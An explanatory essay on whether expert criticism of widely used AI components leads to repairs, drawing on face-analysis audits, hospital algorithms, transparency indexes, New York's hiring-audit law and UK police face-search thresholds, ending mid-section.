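# How expert criticism of widely used AI components changes, or fails to change, practice

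## What are AI components, and what counts as a change in practice?

An AI component is a reusable part of AI systems: a dataset, a pretrained model, a metric for scoring outputs, a file format, a protocol or a training method. Most organisations use many components made by others, often free of charge, in the systems they sell or run, so a flaw in one popular component can end up in many products whose makers never examined it. Academics, security specialists and outside testers regularly publish warnings about such flaws. Some warnings lead to a repair within months, but other flawed components stay in use for years after the people responsible have heard the criticism.

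*AI Supply Chains* (2025) uses "AI supply chains" for the resulting networks of components and the organisations that provide them, and models each network as a directed graph whose nodes are the components. One organisation can appear at several points in such a graph. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot.

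### One product, from dataset to hospital

Suppose that a hospital buys software that sorts patients' written messages by urgency. The product and the numbers attached to it here are invented.

The chain begins at a university, which publishes a dataset of 100,000 messages that paid annotators have labelled as urgent or not. The annotators tended to mark messages in clumsy English as less urgent, whatever the symptoms. The university is the dataset's maintainer, meaning that it publishes the component and can change it at the source. It can correct the labels and release a second version, or take the dataset offline, but it cannot change copies that others have already downloaded.

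An AI laboratory then trains a model on the dataset. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model therefore reproduces the annotators' habit, and correcting the dataset will not fix it unless the laboratory trains it again. A derivative is a dataset or model made from an earlier one, and it can carry the earlier one's flaws. The trained model is a derivative, as would be a trimmed copy of the dataset under a new name or a smaller model that a third party trains to imitate the first.

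The laboratory saves the weights in a file, in a format it chooses. The format determines what the file can hold besides numbers, including whether it can hold instructions that a computer runs when it opens the file. The format's designers can change the specification, but people will still want to open the old files.

A library, which is a package of ready-made code, loads the file and runs the model. Its maintainers set the defaults, which apply when the developer doesn't choose a setting. Here one default might be the cut-off for urgency. The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the library reports "urgent" above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 would catch more of the wrongly ranked messages but also send the nurses more false alarms. A developer in a hurry may never learn that the setting exists.

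The company that sells the finished product is a downstream developer, meaning it builds on components made by others. It can change the cut-off, train the model further on its own messages or buy a different model, but it cannot repair the university's dataset. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use. It can have nurses reread the messages or cancel the contract, while the patients cannot change anything in the chain.

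Those who can change an AI component are often not those who know its flaws. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not know of risks introduced earlier in the supply chain, including that suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Some changes also leave no visible trace. Each organisation along the chain can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives with the user's input, and *Position is Power* (2025) warns that deployers and users will often be unaware of prompts that others have added.

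Attitudes differ along the chain too. *Thinking Upstream* (Wong, 2023) reports interviews by the researchers Widder and Nafus. Developers near the start of the chain thought their work too general in purpose to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt ill-equipped to fix the problems they had inherited. If both groups act on these views, nobody may work on a flaw even when many people are close to it.

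### Kinds of warning and kinds of outcome

In a published audit, people test a system for errors or harms and release the results. The auditors usually had no part in building the system. Auditors of the invented product might write 1,000 pairs of messages describing the same symptoms, one in fluent and one in clumsy English, and report how often the product ranks the two differently. Such an audit names a product, and its maker can rerun the test.

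A research paper more often criticises a component in general. Researchers might relabel a sample of the university's messages with doctors' help and show how much the published labels differ from the new ones. The readers are mostly other researchers, and no particular person has to respond.

A security report describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The person who finds the flaw usually sends the report privately to the maintainer before publishing it. The report can lead to a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which a hospital's technicians can use to check whether they run an affected version. Skewed labels in a dataset ordinarily receive no such number, so the technicians cannot look them up this way.

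In an open letter, the signatories ask a named company or government to act. The letter may contain no new test, in which case its influence comes from who signed it.

What follows a warning can take several forms, which the table sets out for the invented product.

| Outcome | What happens | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at the source | The university corrects the labels and the laboratory retrains the model | Old copies of both |
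| Safer default | The library's maintainers lower the cut-off to 0.3 | The model's bias, and every product with its own cut-off |
| Replacement | The company moves to a model trained on other messages | The old model in other companies' products |
| Withdrawal | The university removes the dataset from publication, with or without a reason | Downloaded copies and derivatives |
| Workaround downstream | The hospital has a nurse read every message the model ranks low | The flaw, for every other customer |
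| No change | The parties carry on, perhaps after a public reply | Everything |

The same criticism can lead to more than one of these outcomes. A maintainer can withdraw one version and repair the next, or one deployer can adopt a workaround while nobody else changes anything. A maintainer's announcement counts as "no change" until somebody alters something. A repair at the source changes practice only for those who take the new version, whereas a safer default reaches developers who update without reading the documentation. This is much of the reason critics are interested in defaults.

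### Measuring a change, and finding its cause

The most direct way to measure change is to repeat the audit. If the two ranks differed in 30% of pairs before and differ in 8% now, the product has improved on that test. But the maker may have trained the model on the published pairs, in which case the figure means little for messages the auditors did not write. The figure also leaves out customers who still run the old version.

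Researchers measure the use of datasets and metrics by counting the papers that use them. The count lags, because a paper can appear a year or more after the researchers chose their data. Unless someone reads the papers, the count includes those that use a dataset only to show what is wrong with it. It misses use by companies that publish nothing and use of derivatives with new names.

References in code are a closer measure of actual use. Anyone can search public code for the command that loads a given file format or model. The results include abandoned projects that nobody runs, and they miss private code and programs that call the component indirectly through another library.

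Downloads by version give an idea of how fast users move to a repaired release. But automatic test systems inflate the counts by fetching the same file repeatedly, and one download by a large company may serve a million people. The flawed version's share of downloads can also fall while its total rises. Suppose it accounts for 90% of 100,000 monthly downloads when the warning appears, and 30% of 500,000 a year later. Its share has fallen by two thirds, but its monthly downloads have risen from 90,000 to 150,000. Whether practice improved depends on whether one asks about the typical user or the amount of exposure.

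Even a well-measured change may have causes other than expert criticism, such as a competitor's better model, a newspaper report of a patient's death, or a new law. One check is to compare a component criticised in an audit with a similar one that nobody criticised. If the error rate of the first falls from 30% to 12% while that of the second falls from 28% to 15%, general progress could explain 13 of the 18 points, leaving 5 that the audit might explain. This estimate could be too high or too low. The second maker may have read the audit and quietly fixed the same fault, and the newspaper and legislators may also have got their information from it. Release notes or internal messages in which maintainers name the criticism as their reason are better evidence, though a company has its own motives for crediting or not crediting its critics.

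### Lock-in

Economists have two standard explanations of why people keep a product with known flaws. One is lock-in, where people stay with an inferior option because anyone who switches alone loses more than they gain. The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still had a letter arrangement that Christopher Sholes and his partners had worked out around 1870, largely to keep the metal typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. On David's estimate, the United States had barely more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon built typewriters without typebars and with other layouts, but the main ones began offering QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David attributed this to touch typing, which its first teachers had adapted to Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines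 that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers owned, so each purchase or course of lessons gave the next person more reason to choose QWERTY. Makers could rearrange keys at little cost, but typists could not easily retrain, so makers adopted the layout typists already knew.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form, first in a working paper of 1983 and then, in the version people usually cite, as Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology gains value with every adopter it already has. Let the natural preference be worth *d* and each earlier adopter *r*. Someone who prefers A will still take B once

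*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > *d*/*r*,

where the *n*s count earlier adopters. With *d* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, a lead of more than 20 is enough. Until then the lead wanders like the running score in a game of coin tosses, and such a score crosses any fixed line sooner or later. From that point every newcomer picks the same technology whatever their own taste, as the simulation guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, and the lead only grows. The order of arrival has settled the winner. Arthur's conclusion was that the result need not be efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily undo it.

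The parallel with AI components is close. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, and a researcher who moves alone to a better one can no longer compare their results with all the earlier ones. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that model providers who bundle developer tools with their models can lock in the developers who build on them.

The keyboard example is disputed. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which had apparently shown that the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would be repaid within ten days of their return to full-time work. He concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and judged it about as good as any alternative. Their later article in Reason, *Typing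 Errors* (1996), examined the Navy report. Fourteen typists had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak machines, while eighteen who retrained on QWERTY had gained only 28%. But the Navy had used the average of the first four tests as the QWERTY group's starting score, and only the first test for the Dvorak group. That difference alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself and owned the patent on the layout.

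Other evidence against David is weaker than it looks. Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) cites a count of the letter pairs in a Mark Twain book that would have risked a jam on an early Remington: 146 with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the first machines and was no accident, but it doesn't show which layout is better on a keyboard without typebars. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 in which no group stayed with an inferior product, a result that Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes with approval. But their subjects did not come to the choice with years of typing practice, which David's account depends on.

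The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that a market held on to a worse standard, but the mechanism David and Arthur described does not depend on it. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* sets a stricter test. People may find a path costly to leave and still lose nothing by staying on it, or they may regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. The paper calls the outcome a market failure only if a better option was feasible and the gain from switching to it exceeded the full cost. David later replied that his critics had misread what his theory implied for policy, and suggested that economists' resistance to the theory was itself a case of lock-in. The test is still useful for flawed AI components, since a developer who keeps using one may have judged correctly that switching would cost more than it gained.

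### Externality

The other explanation is externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than the person whose choice causes them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought the idea to a wide audience in security in 2001 with *Why Information Security is Hard*, which opens with the example of cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

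Anderson also reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against somebody else. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He applied similar reasoning to software platforms, whose owners need outside developers to write programs for them. Strict security makes those developers' work harder, so the owners ship products with little of it and leave users with the burden. The maintainers of a popular AI library are in much the same position when a critic asks them for a stricter default.

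In the invented hospital, the annotators' habit harms the patient whose message waits until morning, while the laboratory would have to pay for retraining and would gain little from it. Lock-in needs a different remedy. If everyone would be better off switching together, a common date or a tool that converts old files may be enough, because nobody needs persuading that the new option is better. But when the people able to make the repair lose nothing by leaving it undone, as in the laboratory's case, someone has to shift the loss onto them. Varian proposed charging network operators for attacks that originate in their networks, since operators can put pressure on their own users. The European Union has taken a similar step with its revised Product Liability Directive, which, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to the manufacturers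 of defective components and software. A patient who wanted to use such a rule would first have to trace a night's delay to a set of labels, and the hospital may never have heard of the dataset.

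## Do companies repair their products after researchers publish the errors?

Companies have repaired products after outsiders published errors in them. The best-documented case concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In the 2010s several technology companies sold this as one feature of a face-analysis service. Developers who used such a service sent it a photograph over the internet and got back labels, but they did not see the model or learn which photographs it was trained on.

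### The face-analysis audits

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese provider. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one existing benchmark and 86.2% in another, so a service could do badly on dark-skinned faces and still score well on either. They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each face's skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the auditors grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

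Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but Microsoft's service misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Photo quality was a possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore tested the South African portraits separately, which had comparable resolution and the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's service still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set, and no one else.

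The auditors notified the companies before the public, much as security specialists do when they find a vulnerability. On 19 December 2017 they sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, in time for Buolamwini to mention it when she presented the paper. Microsoft released its new version after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

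In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table gives the share of faces each service misclassified.

| Service | In the first audit? | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
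| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 8.7% | not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 6.6% | not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved their products most for the group they had served worst, without losing accuracy for other groups. IBM repaired its product the fastest but had the most error remaining afterward.

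The benchmark contains only about 270 darker-skinned women, so one percentage point is fewer than three faces. The sampling error on Amazon's figure is roughly 5 or 6 points either way, too small to explain the gap between it and the figures for Microsoft and Face++.

### Did naming the companies cause the repair?

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity caused the improvement, but nobody ran the benchmark on those two services in 2017. Amazon's figure of 31.4% could have barely changed in a year, or it could have fallen from about 49%, as fast an improvement as IBM's. The method described in the previous section subtracts the progress of an uncriticised product from that of a criticised one. That takes four measurements for each pair of products, and here there are only three.

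The researchers added Amazon after news that it was promoting its service, Rekognition, to police forces, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly taken up the findings of *Gender Shades*, so the two extra companies were not a random sample. Kairos knew of the criticism and said it cared about the problem, but its error rate among darker-skinned women was still 22.5%. That may reflect a small company's budget, or a lack of pressure because nobody had yet published its results.

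The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and both implied that the gains came largely from training on more varied data. Together with the timing, these statements make it unlikely that the audit had no effect. It is unknown how much of the improvement the companies would have made anyway, or when. Each company could also see that the audit named its competitors, and Raji and Buolamwini thought this rivalry might have been part of the pressure.

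Another worry is that the companies may have tuned their products to the benchmark. Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they had not given it to any company between the two audits, but anyone could collect the same portraits from parliamentary websites, and IBM built its own replica. The two researchers acknowledged that a service might do well on these portraits and badly on other faces.

Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) provide a partial check in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* They ran Microsoft's and Amazon's services on the parliamentary portraits and on MORPH, a large collection of police mugshots. They also trained their own classifier without the portraits to see how an untuned model would perform.

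| Error rate among darker-skinned or African-American women | Parliamentary portraits | Mugshots |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Amazon | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| The researchers' own classifier | 19.6% | 17.2% |

By 2021, after the second audit had named Amazon, its error on the portraits had fallen from 31.4% to 3.3%. Its error was twice as high on the mugshots, which should be easy to classify because they have plain backgrounds and even lighting. Microsoft's service did about equally well on both. Qiu and colleagues raised the possibility that the companies had in effect trained on the published portraits. Their figures support this more for Amazon than for Microsoft, though the two collections also differ in that one sorts people by skin type and the other by recorded race. Both companies did far better than the untuned classifier even on the mugshots, so their improvement was not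 limited to the portraits. But Amazon's service still misclassified African-American women about 14 times as often as white men, for whom its error rate was 0.5%.

Face++ did worse when researchers tested it on different faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) used 6,579 photographs of professional cricketers from eight countries, plus copies with noise, blur or a face mask. Accuracy ranged from 98.2% for Microsoft to 38.1% for Face++. The gap between men and women at Face++ reached 38.5 percentage points for players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, against at most 10 for players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa. In August 2018, Face++ had misclassified about 4% of the darker-skinned women in a set of parliamentarians' portraits. It may have changed its model in the meantime, and small cropped pictures from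 a sports website are harder than official portraits. Even so, the 2018 result was not proof that Face++ had fixed the problem.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud-computing arm, AWS, replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which assigns attributes such as sex to a face, but drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. He also complained that they had not disclosed a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a customer should disregard a result, and that they had tested an older version, which Amazon had since replaced in November 2018. Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic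 groups, found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

Buolamwini answered Amazon's points one by one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs a test for bias, whatever its label. She said that a high confidence score can accompany a wrong answer, and that many people who use such services leave the settings at their defaults. She also said that customers may keep running an old version after a new one appears, and asked how many had moved. Amazon, she argued, had published too little about its test images for anyone to judge the result. A group of 26 researchers then backed her and called on Amazon to stop selling the service to police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*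 lists among them Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business.

Amazon had a point that classifying sex and matching faces are different tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that matching software was less likely to mistake two people for the same person when classification software had misjudged the sex of one of them. Photographs of one person were harder to match if the classifier had got that person's sex right in some and wrong in others. An audit of sex classification therefore gives little idea of how often a matching system will point to an innocent person. Tests of matching by the US standards institute NIST later found large racial differences in false matches, but this was separate evidence. The original finding, that Amazon sold a classifier that was wrong about nearly a third of darker-skinned women, did not depend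 on matching results.

The threshold matters too, though it helps Amazon less than Wood implied. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, because it counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. In 2017 IBM's system had been least confident about darker-skinned women. With a threshold, some women who would have received a wrong label receive none, and the error rate leaves them out. The objection about versions is stronger, since Qiu and colleagues' figures show that Amazon did improve its service. But Amazon made the November update after months of public criticism from the American Civil Liberties Union, which had run its own test of Rekognition, so the update is weak evidence that the company would have acted unprompted.

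Protests against racism in policing prompted IBM to leave the face-recognition business in June 2020, more than two years after the audit. A lower error rate would not have addressed the protesters' complaint. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features that inferred sex, age and emotion.

### Two hospital products

The face-analysis companies could repair their services centrally, and anyone with an account could rerun the test. Hospital software is harder to repair centrally, and it is harder to retest because an auditor needs patients' records as well as the product's scores.

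In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that an American teaching hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the threshold for automatic entry, the Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. If equally ill patients had had equal chances of qualifying, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

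The cause was the vendor's choice of what to predict. The score estimated the cost of a patient's care in the coming year as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so the vendor would not have found the problem by checking its forecasts against the next year's bills.

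Obermeyer and his colleagues approached the manufacturer, which reran the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a score that predicted a mixture of cost and health. At equal scores, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The new score cut the difference to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The manufacturer's response was unusually good, since it confirmed the fault in its own data instead of disputing it. But the 84% comes from an experiment on a candidate replacement, and does not show how many hospitals adopted a changed score or what then happened to their patients. Newspapers identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of the UnitedHealth group, which publicly stressed that cost was only one of the things its customers could consider. New York's insurance and health regulators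 wrote to UnitedHealth within days of publication.

Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, responded differently to criticism. Its sepsis model checks a patient's record every few minutes and warns staff when the patient seems to be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals had the model, but few outsiders had tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

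The Michigan team measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had claimed between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but the team found 0.63. At a warning level within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, and it missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, the patients for whom a warning is most useful.

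Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital does before switching the model on. In October 2022, the health news service STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised each hospital to train the model on its own patients' data before use. It had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. That last change addressed an obvious complaint, since a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

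Later research on the original version supported the critics. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, with lower values at hospitals whose patients had more cancer and other serious illness. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, went back to Michigan's records and varied the cutoff for counting the model's predictions. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that existed because staff were already worried about the patient.

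These studies did not test the overhaul, so they cannot show whether it worked. Epic's solution also makes the question harder to answer. If every hospital trains its own copy, a poor result in Michigan is weak evidence about Ohio, and Epic can pass responsibility for a weak model to the hospital. Large teaching hospitals can employ people to train and check their copies, but a small rural hospital may have nobody to do this and would have gained more from a better default model.

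### Repeated publicity

Each of these audits was done only once or twice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is repeated, but it scores what companies disclose rather than how their products behave. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere wrote 100 yes-or-no questions for the makers of large general-purpose AI models, covering topics such as the sources of training data, the labour and computing power involved, and how people use the model. A company gets a point for each item it discloses.

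The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies. They averaged 37 points out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. The second edition, in May 2024, scored fourteen companies, and the average rose to 58. Much of the gain came from a change in procedure. The researchers had searched for the information themselves the first time, but for the second edition they asked the companies to submit reports. Each company disclosed on average about 17 items that it had not made public before.

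By the third edition, in December 2025, the average had dropped back to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers had revised the questions and made some of them harder, so the fall overstates any decline in disclosure. The three averages are a poor measure of progress because the companies, the questions and the method of collection all changed between editions. By contrast, *Gender Shades* and its sequel used the same faces and the same calculations, so a reader can tell that Microsoft improved. Within the third edition, companies scored on the same questions were as much as 81 points apart, so a low score does not push every company to disclose more.

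### Compulsory publicity

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5% and the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

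Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for these summaries. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applications, which often includes some automated screening. Comparing the two figures overstates evasion, since not all of these companies use the tools the law covers, or use them on candidates in New York. But employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law. Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier team that found only 13 reports and called the situation "null compliance", because a missing report could mean either that an employer was breaking the law or that it had concluded the law did not apply.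 In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, pointed to weak enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

The audits that employers do publish are hard to interpret because employers often do not know the sex or race of many applicants. The earlier team counted 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the published results could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 250 men and 85 of 250 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.85, and another 500 applicants have not stated their sex. If half of these are men, of whom 110 advance, and half are women, of whom 70 advance, the ratio over all the applicants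 is 0.74.

The law also makes it hard to tell whether any tool has improved. As far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers and auditors posted each year's report over the previous one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its site before the team had checked its figures. To follow a single product from year to year, as Raji and Buolamwini did with those of Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, researchers must save each report before the employer replaces it.

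## What happens when users prefer the setting with more errors?

A maintainer or a buyer can make a component safer by changing a setting, but the people who use it every day can ask for the old setting back. British police chiefs learned that software used to search custody photographs for suspects' faces made more errors for some groups, so they tightened its setting. In 2024, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs loosened it again within weeks.

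### How a face search works

In a retrospective search, officers have a picture of someone, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, and want a name. The software converts the face to a list of numbers, compares it with every stored photograph, gives each a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. It leaves out any photograph that scores below a set threshold, so the list can be empty.

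Suppose the three best photographs score 0.91, 0.78 and 0.72. A threshold of 0.7 returns all three people, 0.8 returns only the first, and 0.95 returns nobody. If the first photograph shows the suspect, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes two innocent people from the results. But if the suspect is the second person, and scored lower because the camera caught him at an angle, the same change removes him and returns only an innocent person.

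The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports both kinds of error for the Cognitec software that British police use. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, took pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. Some searches included the volunteer's own photograph, while others left it out, so that any candidate the software returned was someone else.

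| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned only strangers, all volunteers | The same, Black women | The same, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first column covers searches with the person's photograph in the collection, and the other three cover searches without it. At 0.8, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a stranger as a search for a white woman. At 0.7 it was only about five times as likely, but the harm was greater because far more searches for Black women returned a stranger.

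The strictest setting, 0.9, was unequal in another way. It produced no false matches, but the software missed 17% of the Black men whose photographs were in the collection and only 1% of the Asian men. A missed match deprives the investigation of a lead, whereas a false match can send the police to the home of someone who happens to be in the database.

The laboratory's pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. Police pictures are often worse, and the real collection is about a hundred times larger, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. So the percentages probably don't apply to police work, though the same trade-off still applies.

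### A few weeks at the stricter setting

Police forces across the UK search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home office, the British interior ministry, buys the search software and updated it in 2021. Tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men, according to police chiefs' documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that in 2023 Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, told MPs that a different police system showed bias when run at low match thresholds.

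In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found the national software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal of that order to the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a later official inspection, says the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and reversed it the same month.

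According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but forces found that a "once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

The published figures do not show how many of the 420 lost results included the right person. Two invented cases fit the same totals. In the first, 150 of the 1,000 people searched for have a photograph in the database. The looser setting finds all 150 and returns only strangers in another 410 searches, while the stricter one finds 140 and returns no strangers. Switching to the stricter setting therefore loses 10 true leads and 410 false ones. In the second case, 400 of the people are in the database, but many of the pictures are poor. The looser setting finds 360 of them and returns only strangers in 200 searches, while the stricter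 one again finds 140 and returns no strangers. Switching then causes a serious loss of 220 true leads, along with 200 false ones.

Some evidence leans towards the first case. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported that almost 98% of searches in Scotland gave no match or lead. That figure measures what was left after officers had reviewed the results, so it is not comparable with the 56%, but it suggests that many candidate lists were useless. In London, *Who polices policing AI?* (New Statesman, 2026) reported figures obtained by Mike Neville, a former detective, showing that the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025. Software accounted for 2,126 of them, which is still a useful number, and people recognised the rest. Settling the question would require a record of what happened to each candidate, but inspectors found in 2026 that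 forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the technology.

### The police case and the critics' case

The Home Office defends the setting by pointing to the checks officers make after the search. According to its *Summary* (2025), a trained operator first compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer then reviews any match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. If these checks are reliable, it is reasonable to use a threshold that lets through more false matches, just as doctors accept false alarms from a first screening test because a second test will catch them. A missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified, and later checks won't recover it. The Home Office also stressed that at the police setting the software found the right person in over 99% of the laboratory's searches where a match existed.

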